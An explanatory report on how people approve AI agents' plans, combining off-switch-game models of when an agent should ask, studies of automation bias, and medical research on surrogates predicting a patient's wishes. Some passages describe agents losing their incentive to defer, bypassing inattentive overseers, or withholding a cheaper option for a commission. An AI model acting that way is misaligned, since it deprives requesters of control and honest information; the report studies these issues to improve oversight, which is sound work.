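# Approving AI agent plans when only the requester knows what was wanted

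## Which failures only the requester can see

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, files or a command line. The requester is the person who gives it the task, and the result is right if it is what that person wanted. Many agents first draw up a plan and ask the requester to approve it, so that the requester can correct a mistake before the agent spends money or deletes a file.

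Other people and AI systems can also check plans, and they will catch many mistakes as well as the requester would. But some mistakes depend on preferences and circumstances that the requester has never put into words, so a plan may look faultless to everyone but the requester. Researchers can study in several ways whether requesters notice such mistakes when they approve a plan, and whether another procedure would serve them better than a yes or no.

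### From a request to a plan

Suppose a consultant in Copenhagen types one line to an agent: "Book my trip to London for the client meeting on 14 May." The agent can search airline and hotel sites and read the consultant's calendar, which shows that the meeting ends at 14:30. Real requests can be even vaguer. *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google's help page for an agent that works across a person's apps, gives "Plan and manage my business trip to London" as an example task, with no date.

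Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, describe how planning agents commonly handle a request. The agent first turns it into a specification, a list of conditions that a plan must meet. A planner then searches for a complete plan that satisfies all of them. Some conditions are fixed, such as the destination, the dates and the number of travellers. The rest are preferences, which the planner treats as equally strict even though the requester would readily trade many of them for something else. A traveller who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 might accept one rated 3.3 if the meals were cheap enough.

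The consultant's request specifies London, 14 May and one traveller, but no preferences, so the agent has to supply them: the cheapest fare, a hotel near the client and a return home the same evening. The request is therefore underspecified, meaning that it leaves open a choice that matters to the requester.

Let C be the specification, S(C) the set of plans that meet it, and A the set of plans that the requester would accept. If a plan is in S(C) but not in A, the agent may propose it, and the requester should reject it. If a plan is in A but not in S(C), the requester never sees a plan they would have accepted. Plan approval directly protects against only the first error, because a requester who approves or rejects one plan learns nothing about the plans that the specification excluded.

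### Where a person can step in

Once the plan is settled, the agent opens a site, picks a fare, fills in a form and pays, each as a separate action. The consultant can intervene at four points.

- A clarifying question comes before the plan or during the work. The agent might ask, "Do you need to be home by a certain time?"
- In plan approval, the requester accepts, edits or rejects the proposed course of action before it starts.
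- A permission prompt asks the requester to allow one single action during the work, such as a payment of £148 to an airline.
- Review of the finished result comes last, with the tickets already in the consultant's inbox.

Commercial agents combine clarifying questions, plan review and final confirmation in different ways. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes all three for a request like "Book a ride to the airport". Gemini may ask for details, the user reviews and confirms an action plan if needed, and the user completes the final step, such as confirming the ride. Google holds the user responsible for what Gemini does during the task, including unexpected purchases.

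Coding agents separate plan approval from permission prompts more sharply. In plan mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code explores the files and writes a plan, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor or send the agent back to planning. Permission prompts are a separate setting, so a user who has approved a plan can still choose to review each edit. xAI's *Plan Mode* recommends planning first when requirements are unclear or a restructuring would have a high impact, and skipping the plan for renames and obvious fixes.

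OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* distinguishes permission to visit a website from confirmation of a consequential action there, such as a booking or payment. It also tells users to check the result before relying on it.

A check at one stage does not replace a check at another. The prompt to pay £148 may be correct as a payment even though the flight is the wrong one. An agent can also carry out a sound plan incorrectly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that selects museum tickets for the wrong day, an error no one could have seen in its plan to buy them.

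### Three faults in one plan

The agent now shows the consultant this plan:

- Outbound flight: Copenhagen to London, 13 April, 17:30
- Hotel: one night from 13 May, £240, five minutes on foot from the client's office
- Return flight: London to Copenhagen, 14 May, 20:05, landing at 22:55

The outbound flight leaves a month early. Anyone can see this by comparing the plan with the request, and even without the request, the flight and hotel dates do not match. A colleague, a second AI system or a simple program that compares dates could catch the error.

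The hotel costs more than the £180 a night that the employer's travel rules allow in London. Neither the request nor the plan shows this, but a third-party reviewer (any human or AI, other than the requester, who checks the agent's plan or actions) can find the problem if they have the rules. The company's travel office may well catch it more reliably than the consultant, who last read the rules two years ago.

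The return flight has a different kind of fault. The flight is cheap, on the right day and within the rules, but it would leave the consultant with a half-hour drive home from the airport in the dark. The consultant has avoided driving in the dark since an eye operation and has told nobody at work. This is a requester-dependent failure, meaning a fault that nobody can recognise without knowing something the requester has not stated. One can test for it by imagining a colleague who sends the same words, works for the same employer and has the same calendar. If the plan would be right for the colleague but wrong for the consultant, the fault depends on the requester.

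Whether only the requester can see a failure depends on what has been written down. If the consultant had put "no night driving" in the calendar, any reviewer with access to the calendar could have objected to the flight. Agents increasingly have that access. Google's *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you* describes how the system builds itineraries around a person's existing plans and preferences. The AI judge in *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a test of planning under constraints, also relies on a written list of the user's preferences to decide whether a plan violates them. Without that list in its instructions, the judge would have only the request and the plan to go on.

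A third-party reviewer without the missing fact may still notice that a fact is missing. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for interactive sessions in recent versions, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* discusses a user who said "cancel my job". The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewing model is meant to block this, because the user may have meant a different job. It cannot work out which one, so it can only block the action or ask, and first it has to recognise that the instruction is ambiguous. Even that is hard with the London trip, because most travellers would take the 20:05 flight without a thought and nothing about it suggests that a fact is missing.

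Better models should make the first two faults rarer, because the agent can read the information it needs to avoid them. A more capable agent may also guess better or ask better questions, but it can't work out an unstated fact about the consultant's eyesight just by planning better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to stay important as models improve, partly because a user's sense of what is correct is subjective and changes during the task.

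### What each side knows

Reading the plan carefully is not enough, because the requester lacks information too. While searching, the agent found a 17:40 flight that would have brought the consultant home before dark, but it chose a later one that was £60 cheaper. The consultant does not know that the earlier flight exists, or that the agent weighed price against arrival time. Knowledge is split between the requester, who knows what was wanted, and the agent, which has the record of what it found and chose. Researchers have modelled this split mathematically.

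An approval can therefore fail in two ways. The plan may give the landing time of 22:55, but the consultant, busy with something else, approves it without reading that far. Or the plan may list only "return flight, evening of 14 May", and the consultant reads every word but approves it because it omits the landing time they would have objected to. Reading more carefully would prevent only the first failure. A more detailed plan would help with the second, but its length may make the first more likely.

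Requesters also don't always know in advance what they want. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how agents work with users on shopping and travel tasks, sorts preferences by how they come to light, using a flight to New York as an example. The traveller has forgotten to mention the dates, which the agent can find out by asking. Layovers are negotiable. The budget may rule out every available flight, so that agent and traveller have to agree on an alternative. And the traveller may not realise that checked luggage matters until the agent mentions a fare that includes it. *AcCoRD* calls this last kind a triggered preference and holds that direct questions cannot elicit it, because the traveller has nothing to report yet.

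The consultant already knows that driving at night is a problem, and a question about arrival times would probably bring this up. But the consultant might start wanting to be home for dinner only after seeing the 17:40 flight next to the 20:05. Zhang and colleagues think people usually find out what they would accept as they see concrete options.

### Approval without judgement

Several terms describe what goes wrong when a person approves something without weighing it. They overlap, but their causes differ.

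Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is at hand. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, as when the consultant overlooks the hotel's price because the agent raised no warning. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's recommendation without checking other information, or despite contrary information, as when the consultant sees the landing time, remembers the drive home and approves anyway, assuming the agent had its reasons.

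Approval fatigue is the loss of attention to repeated approval requests. Anthropic uses the term for what happens when Claude Code users click "approve" so often that they stop looking closely at what they approve. A long enough run of prompts can cause it even in users who don't particularly trust the system.

Rubber-stamping means approving something without judging it, for whatever reason. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on automated hiring, Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person has real influence over a decision before it takes effect, and the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Someone who only applies the system's output does not meet that standard. By the same reasoning, clicking "approve" does not prove that the requester has judged the plan.

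### Drawing out what the requester has not said

Instead of asking only for a yes or no, the agent can use elicitation, which means drawing out the requester's unstated preferences through questions, options or stated assumptions. The agent could ask when the consultant needs to be home, or show the two return flights side by side with their prices. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them, which matters most when the requester has not yet formed a preference.

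An assumption list shows the choices the agent made where the request was silent. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues separate assumptions from requirements. A requirement is something one can write down before the task begins, such as that a search for a Friday train ticket must cover Friday. An assumption is a decision that affects the result but is hard to foresee, as when an agent pricing a museum membership assumes that the buyer will bring no guests. For the London trip, the list might read, "I assumed that a lower fare matters more to you than an earlier arrival." From that sentence, the consultant can connect the agent's choice with the drive home.

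Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that an agent would overburden the user by asking about every small choice, yet small choices can matter. The agent has to decide which choices to raise without knowing which ones the requester cares about.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

Formal models show when a question is worth the interruption, given assumptions about what each side knows and how much harm a mistake would do. They can't show whether those assumptions hold for real people. Evidence relevant to third-party reviewers comes from studies in which researchers ask one person to guess what another would choose, then compare the guess with the actual choice. If even a spouse often guesses wrong, a stranger who reads the same request has little chance of guessing right.

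In experiments on automation bias and on agent plans, researchers can plant errors and count how many people catch them. This measures detection cleanly, but it favours errors that the experimenter can recognise. To test for failures that only the requester can see, researchers have to use participants' own wishes or assign them wishes to act on, and an assigned wish is fresher in the mind than an old habit.

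Usage records from deployed agents count approvals, edits and interruptions on real work. Good plans would produce a high approval rate, but so would inattentive users. Interviews can help distinguish the two. Incident reports document actual damage, but they don't count the faults that requesters caught in time or never noticed.

Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks, can leave out part of the request and measure whether an agent asks for it or guesses. The user in these tests is often another AI model with a script of hidden preferences, so the score measures only the agent's behavior. Interface trials with human participants compare a plain plan with questions, options or a list of assumptions, and can measure errors caught, time spent and how confident people were when they were wrong.

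## Formal models of when to ask the requester

An agent with a finished plan can carry it out, drop it or submit it for approval. Submitting it takes the requester's time, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often plans are wrong, how much harm a wrong plan does and how likely the requester is to notice the error. Several mathematical models combine these quantities, most of them derived from a model of a robot with an off switch.

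### Approval as an off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models when a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot moves first and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its intended action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows how good the action would be. The game describes plan approval if "act" means carrying out a plan and "switch off" means rejecting it.

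Let U be what the plan is worth to the requester, where having no plan at all is worth 0. The results are then:

| Agent's move | Requester would approve | Requester would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan without asking | U | U |
| Submit the plan for approval | U | 0 |
| Drop the plan | 0 | 0 |

The agent does not know U, but it has a probability for each value U might take. If it cannot ask, it should carry out the plan when the average, E[U], is above zero and drop it otherwise, which gives max(E[U], 0). A requester who knows U and never errs lets through only the plans that are worth having, which gives E[max(U, 0)]. The value of deferring to the requester is the difference:

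E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the expected value of asking the requester is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the agent is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the decision theory result that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. An agent that acts without asking gets an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it defers to a perfect requester, who approves every good plan and rejects every bad one, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Deferring therefore gains 6, the expected harm avoided (0.2 × 30). If only 1% of the agent's plans were bad, acting alone would yield 9.6 and deferring 9.9, so the gain would shrink to 0.3.

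All of this gain comes from the link between the requester's answer and U. If a person approves with a fixed probability p, whatever the plan is worth, submitting it yields p × E[U]. In the example, approving on a coin toss yields 1 and approving every plan yields 2, neither of which is better than the agent acting alone. A reviewer with no information about U can't improve on the agent either, because their best option is to judge every plan by the average and approve it.

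Most third-party reviewers know something, though. Suppose half of the bad plans break the employer's travel rules and the other half conflict with a wish the requester has told nobody about. A travel office that catches every breach of the rules raises the value from 2 to 5. More careful review cannot raise it to 8, because the remaining 3 depends on knowing the requester's wish.

### Requesters who make mistakes

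If the requester accepts every good plan but stops a bad one only with probability q, the value of submitting a plan is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 30, or 2 + 6q. That value is 5 when the requester catches half of the bad plans. Experiments on automation bias have measured such detection rates.

Requesters may also turn down plans they would have liked. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for both mistakes and shows that the agent's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average worth of a good plan and of a bad one, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. If g is the chance that the requester accepts a good plan, the expected value of asking in the example becomes 8g − 6(1 − q). If the requester mistakenly rejects one good plan in ten, this equals 1.2 + 6q,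 and asking beats acting alone only if the requester stops more than about 13% of the bad plans.

Rubber-stamping can also do harm. If a bad plan loses 50 instead of 30, the average plan is worth −2, and an agent with nobody to ask should drop it. If the requester accepts every good plan and rejects a bad one with probability q, submitting the plan is worth −2 + 10q, so it is worthwhile only if q is above 0.2. Below that, approval lets through plans that the agent should otherwise have dropped.

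Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of error, in which the person approves a plan with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's value to the person and β measures how noisy their choices are. At β = 0 the person makes no mistakes, and as β grows their choices approach a coin toss. For any β above 0, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. With β = 10, the requester in the example would approve 73% of the good plans but only 5% of the bad ones, for a value of about 5.6.

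That may describe someone who has understood the plan and is wavering between two similar options. It fits requester-dependent failures less well. A consultant who stops reading before the landing time will miss it whether the drive home would be unpleasant or dangerous. Wängberg and colleagues' five numbers suit this case better because they do not tie the requester's accuracy to the size of the loss.

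Both models also give the agent a reason to bypass a requester who errs often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. The same mathematics can lead an agent to bypass an inattentive adult, even though the adult may know the one fact that the agent lacks.

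### When a review is worth its cost

In the original game, asking is free. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, drop this assumption, because a person has to read the proposal and think about it while the agent waits. Let each review cost c. In the example, asking now pays only if 6q is greater than c. For any plan that the agent would otherwise carry out, and a requester who never rejects a good one, the condition is:

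detection rate × probability that the plan is bad × harm if it is bad > cost of the review

If asking has a cost of 1, it is worthwhile only if the requester catches more than one bad plan in six. A requester who catches half of the bad plans should review plans with a possible loss of 30 only if more than one in fifteen is bad. As agents improve, the share of bad plans will eventually fall below that threshold, and asking about every plan will no longer be worthwhile, even though the requester is as attentive as before. If only one plan in a hundred is bad, the same requester should review a plan only if the possible loss exceeds 200.

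Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be useless. An agent that takes the burden of asking into account will sometimes act without permission even when it is unsure about the action. If repeated requests cause approval fatigue, each one has another drawback, because it makes the requester less likely to catch a fault in the next plan.

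The same calculation applies to clarifying questions. Plan approval is the case where the agent asks "May I do this?" and the requester can answer only yes or no. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the underlying idea, the value of information, to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. A question is worth how much its answer improves the decision that follows, minus the burden of asking it.

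*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure called REVOIR for agents built on language models. A language model first writes down several guesses about what the user wants and gives each a weight. For a candidate question, it simulates the answers the user might give, revises the weights after each answer and estimates how good the best action would then be. The agent subtracts the user's effort and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still be worthless if the answer would not change the agent's action, such as asking whether the consultant drinks tea or coffee when choosing a flight.

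The researchers tested REVOIR on household tasks with simulated users whose preferences the agent had to discover. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an agent that always asked. In another test, on ambiguous questions, users could easily correct an answer. REVOIR then often answered at once, because a correction would supply the same information as a reply to a question. If an agent had already bought a non-refundable ticket, a correction would come too late. Without REVOIR, reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

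*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to four tasks, including flight booking. Its method matched or beat the best rules that the researchers had tuned by hand for each task, scoring up to 1.36 utility points higher when the penalty for asking a question was high. In both studies the researcher or user has to set that penalty, and neither method can measure how much a particular interruption bothers a particular person.

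### Who should tell whom

In the models so far, the requester knows everything that matters about the plan. In practice, the agent knows some things the requester doesn't, such as which flights it rejected. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to this situation and illustrates it with a File Deletion Game.

A requester wants to delete some files. The requester's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the requester knows which. The agent has obtained code that works on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the agent knows which one. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

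| Requester's system | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 stands for a crashed computer and the −1 for code that fails harmlessly. Each of the four cases has probability 1/4, so one can work out the value of each way of dividing the decision.

- If the agent never asks, it runs the code made for 1.0, which is worth +1 on average. The code made for 2.0 averages 0, so running it makes no difference. The total value is 1/2.
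- If the agent always asks, the requester has to decide from the version number alone. On version 1.0, approval would average −1, so the requester refuses. On version 2.0 it would average +2, so the requester approves. The value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.
- The best policy without communication is to run the code made for 1.0 at once and ask only about the code made for 2.0, which the requester approves on version 2.0 alone. The value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.
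- If the two share what they know, the code runs only when it matches the system. The value is (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Even with a perfectly rational requester, asking for approval every time is worth only half as much as sharing the facts. A requester on version 1.0 who sees every request can't tell good code from code that will crash the computer, so they have to refuse both.

Garber and colleagues also prove general results about who should decide when one player's observations are redundant, meaning they add nothing to what the other player already knows about the situation. The agent can always defer without loss if its own observations are redundant, and can always act without asking if the human's are. The second result applies to a third-party reviewer who sees only the request, the plan and the agent's own sources, so the agent gains nothing by asking that reviewer.

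The theorem assumes that both players in the game reason perfectly, so neither can overlook something in plain view. Real readers can overlook things, so a second reader may still catch a mistake such as the wrong date for the consultant's outbound flight. The theorem therefore counts against third-party review only where the fault depends on information the reviewer lacks.

If one player can tell the other everything they have observed, the other can make the decision. There is a best policy in which the agent never asks for approval if the requester tells it everything, and one in which it always asks if it tells the requester everything. In the File Deletion Game, both policies reach the full value of 2. For the London trip, either the consultant mentions the night driving and the agent books the 17:40 flight, or the agent shows both flights and the consultant chooses.

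Moving context in either direction works equally well in the game only because there is no penalty for sending messages and each player has just one fact to send. The consultant has thousands of facts that might affect a trip and doesn't know which flights the agent is comparing, while the agent has a long record of searches and can't tell which line would worry the consultant. The agent can reuse context from the requester on the next trip. Context from the agent needs the requester's attention each time, but it leaves the decision with the person who knows what was wanted.

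The agent may also ask less often when the requester has more information. Garber and colleagues show this in a version of the game with three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. If the requester can see only the first digit of the version number, the agent's best policy is to ask every time, which has a value of 1. If the requester can see the whole number, the best policy is to run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. This has a value of 4/3, compared with 7/6 for asking every time. Letting the agent communicate more to the requester, or giving the agent less information, can also make it ask less often.

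Fewer approval requests do not by themselves indicate worse oversight. More information never lowers the value of the best joint policy. But if the requester ignores what the agent's decision to ask implies, giving the requester more information can make the outcome worse.

### What a request for approval reveals

In the best policy without communication, the agent asks only about code made for version 2.0, so the requester can infer from being asked that the code is for that version. This works only if the requester makes that inference. Tong (2026) examines what happens if they don't in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*.

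A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. To this operator, the action is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the action looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. The operator would therefore let it go ahead, and would intervene only if the chance seemed higher than about 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100, and the robot predicts that it wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot doesn't ask and the stack will probably fall.

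If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the action on receiving a request. Under that rule, asking is worthwhile if the robot estimates more than about a 12% chance that the operator would want to stop a dangerous retrieval. In the example, the robot's estimate is 50%, and the rule yields 96 more on average than never asking. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, or rare enough to be informative.

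An agent that submits every plan sends no such signal, because the consultant receives the same request for a routine booking as for one where the agent accepted a later arrival to save £60. Asking about fewer plans could make each request more informative, but only about problems the agent can recognise as possible, so it still couldn't warn the consultant about an eye operation it has never heard of.

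### Approving without knowing

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager may have the right to overrule all of a subordinate's proposals but in practice let the subordinate decide.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can choose one of several projects or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be very bad for the superior. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests match. A superior who has investigated picks their own favourite, but one who hasn't will approve the subordinate's proposal, because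 αB is better than nothing and picking a project blindly could be disastrous.

Rubber-stamping is sensible here, even for a superior who is neither lazy nor too trusting. Likewise, in the earlier example, a requester who cannot tell good plans from bad ones should approve them all, because the average plan is worth 2.

If the subordinate finds a project with probability e, the benefit to the superior of being a little more likely to be informed is (1 − αe)B. If B is 10 and the subordinate always finds a project, this benefit falls from 2 at α = 0.8 to 0.5 at α = 0.95. A superior therefore checks less as proposals get better, and approves more of them without knowing what they contain. Aghion and Tirole find that urgency and having many subordinates have a similar effect. The superior may approve without checking at all if the deadline is short or the subordinate's interests match their own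 closely enough. Someone who supervises several AI agents at once, or who wants an agent to buy a ticket before the price goes up, is in much the same position.

An uninformed superior can still make some use of formal authority. In a variation of the model, one of the subordinate's possible projects would cause the superior a loss, so the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules that project out. A requester could likewise insist on seeing the arrival time before approving any flight, but would have to know which danger to ask about.

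Aghion and Tirole argue that close supervision discourages subordinates from looking for good projects, because the superior may overrule them, which gives firms a reason to delegate. This argument applies less easily to AI agents, since an agent will presumably search just as hard for flights after the requester has rejected its last three plans.

### Where the assumptions break down

The off-switch game and most of its successors assume that the agent and the requester have the same goal, that the requester knows what that goal is, and that there is only one decision to make.

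Human subordinates often have their own aims, and Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the superior's benefits from withholding information that would make checking easier. A booking agent whose operator earned a commission could have a similar incentive to leave a cheaper flight out of its plan. The off-switch result can fail even without a conflict of interest. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructs cases where an agent loses its incentive to follow shutdown instructions because its model of what people value is wrong.

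The value-of-deferring formula shows how this can happen, because the agent has to calculate the gain from asking using its own probabilities. If its model of travellers doesn't include people who avoid driving in the dark, it may assign zero probability to the 20:05 flight being a bad choice. The calculated gain from asking is then zero, however large the real gain is. An agent that decides for itself when to ask will therefore be least likely to ask when it is wrong but has no doubt.

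In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes making deference independent of this calculation. The agent has five separate objectives, including deference, truthfulness and the task itself, with weights so far apart that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. A fixed rule that every payment needs confirmation has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Both approaches ensure that the requester gets the question, but they don't supply the missing landing time.

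The assumption that the requester knows what they want is just as important. In the original game the person knows U exactly, but a traveller who hasn't yet realised that checked luggage matters to them knows no more about that preference than a stranger does. If a third of the bad plans in the earlier example are bad because of preferences the requester hasn't discovered yet, even a perfectly attentive requester reaches 6 instead of 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The off switch is their game's only source of information about what the person wants, and an agent with other sources might have reason to learn first and defer later, or not at all.

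Real tasks also contain more than one decision. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 each time and the other +1. The agent proposes the bad action and the person tells it to shut off. It should obey if the game has only one round, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the other action, because it has learned only that the first was unwelcome. This problem does not arise if the person has a third reply, "wait", which rejects the action without ending the work. Plan approval also needs to distinguish rejecting a plan from ending the task, because a bare "no" to the London plan could mean that the consultant wants a different flight or has decided not to go.

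Longer plans are harder to judge, so requesters will probably make more mistakes with them. Freedman and Gleave consider checking each small step with the requester instead, which makes each judgement easier but increases the number of checks in proportion to the length of the task. The best interval between checks depends on how long a check takes and how much work it can save.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models such a sequence. At every step the agent either acts or asks, while the human either trusts or oversees, and both asking and overseeing can carry a cost. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the costs and rewards, the human is no worse off whenever the agent benefits from acting more independently. It presents these conditions as a specification for designers to meet. In the main test, two language models learned to play the agent and the human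 on tasks with incomplete instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Safety violations fell, and oversight was concentrated on the risky steps. The simulated human did not get tired and had no private wishes like the consultant's.

In a sequence of decisions, the value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* notes that theories of interruption and of the value of information all predict this. At any point in the task, the agent can ask when the consultant needs to be home, but the answer is worth much less after the agent has bought a non-refundable ticket.

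## Studies of how well others predict a person's wishes

In the off-switch models, a third-party reviewer who sees only the request, the plan and the agent's sources cannot catch a fault that depends on an unstated wish. Real reviewers also know what most people want, and some know the requester well. Medical researchers have measured how well people with such knowledge predict a patient's wishes, because doctors often have to treat patients who can no longer decide for themselves.

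### Relatives who decide for a patient

If a patient in the United States cannot make a medical decision and has named nobody to make it for them, most states direct doctors to a relative. This relative, called a surrogate, has to make the choice the patient would have made, even if the surrogate would prefer a different one. To test whether surrogates can do this, researchers describe the same imaginary situations to the patient and the surrogate separately. In one, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and will probably never wake. The patient says whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, and the surrogate predicts the patient's answer.

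Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a review of 16 such studies, covering 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses between yes and no. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than relatives assigned by law, and several studies found doctors even less accurate.

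Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that uses no knowledge of the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and refuse it otherwise. In the situations where a comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these situations were easier than the rest.

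On average, surrogates who knew the patient predicted the patient's wishes no better than a rule about people in general. An AI reviewer that knows only what most people want might do as well as a spouse. But the rule gives the same answer for every patient in the same situation, so it is wrong about everyone who differs from the majority. Requester-dependent failures occur when the requester is one of those people.

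Partners also overestimate how well they know each other's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over what their partner wanted at the end of life, and compared their replies with the partner's own. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% were right, although more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Almost 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner. People who said they knew their partner's general wishes very well correctly predicted only 0.66 more of the 11 answers, on average, than people who said they knew little. A reviewer's confidence that a plan will satisfy the requester is therefore weak evidence that it will.

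### Agreement and chance

Respondents in the Swiss study predicted their partners' wishes best, with 81% accuracy, when asked about life-prolonging treatment with little hope of recovery. About 95% of respondents wanted to forgo this treatment. Guessing "forgo" for every partner would therefore have been more accurate than the respondents' answers, some of which were that they had no idea.

Raw agreement can therefore be high even if one person knows nothing particular about the other. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

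κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as randomly paired answers would, and negative if they agree less often than that.

In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 emergency patients who had not had a stroke, each with a relative or friend as surrogate, about four imaginary stroke decisions. The first was whether to accept a clot-dissolving drug or have no treatment. Patient and surrogate agreed in 96% of pairs. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so patients and surrogates paired at random would agree in 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 95.1% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.18.

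The counts also show how often surrogates recognised a patient who wanted the less common option:

| Decision | Agreement | Kappa | Patients who chose the less common option | Surrogate chose the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 5 | 1 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 19 | 2 |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 0.11 | 43 | 9 |
| Drug or a trial that adapts to early results | 49% | −0.02 | 84 | 41 |

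For the adaptive trial, the surrogates' predictions were no better than chance. They did slightly better for the standard trial, which they chose for 21% of the patients who wanted it and 11% of those who did not, but they still failed to choose it for 34 of the 43 patients who wanted to take part. On a scale from 0 to 10, their average certainty that the patient had made the same choice was at least 7.5 for each of the four decisions.

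Bryant and colleagues warn against reading too much into kappa here. When nearly everyone makes the same choice, a few disagreements push kappa close to zero, which is known as the kappa paradox. They prefer AC1, which corrects for chance differently and gives 0.96 for the first decision but −0.01 for the last. An agreement rate of 96% is good for an emergency doctor who has to treat most patients correctly, but the last column of the table is more relevant to someone who relies on a reviewer to notice unusual wishes.

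The same arithmetic applies to plans. If 95 of 100 travellers would be happy with the consultant's 20:05 flight, a reviewer who approves it for all 100 agrees with the requester 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad bookings, which is a detection rate of zero in the models of when to ask.

### Talking about it beforehand

The review of 16 studies found that surrogates were no more accurate when patients had told them their wishes. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles, some of them more recent, and found conflicting results. Surrogates' median accuracy was 71%.

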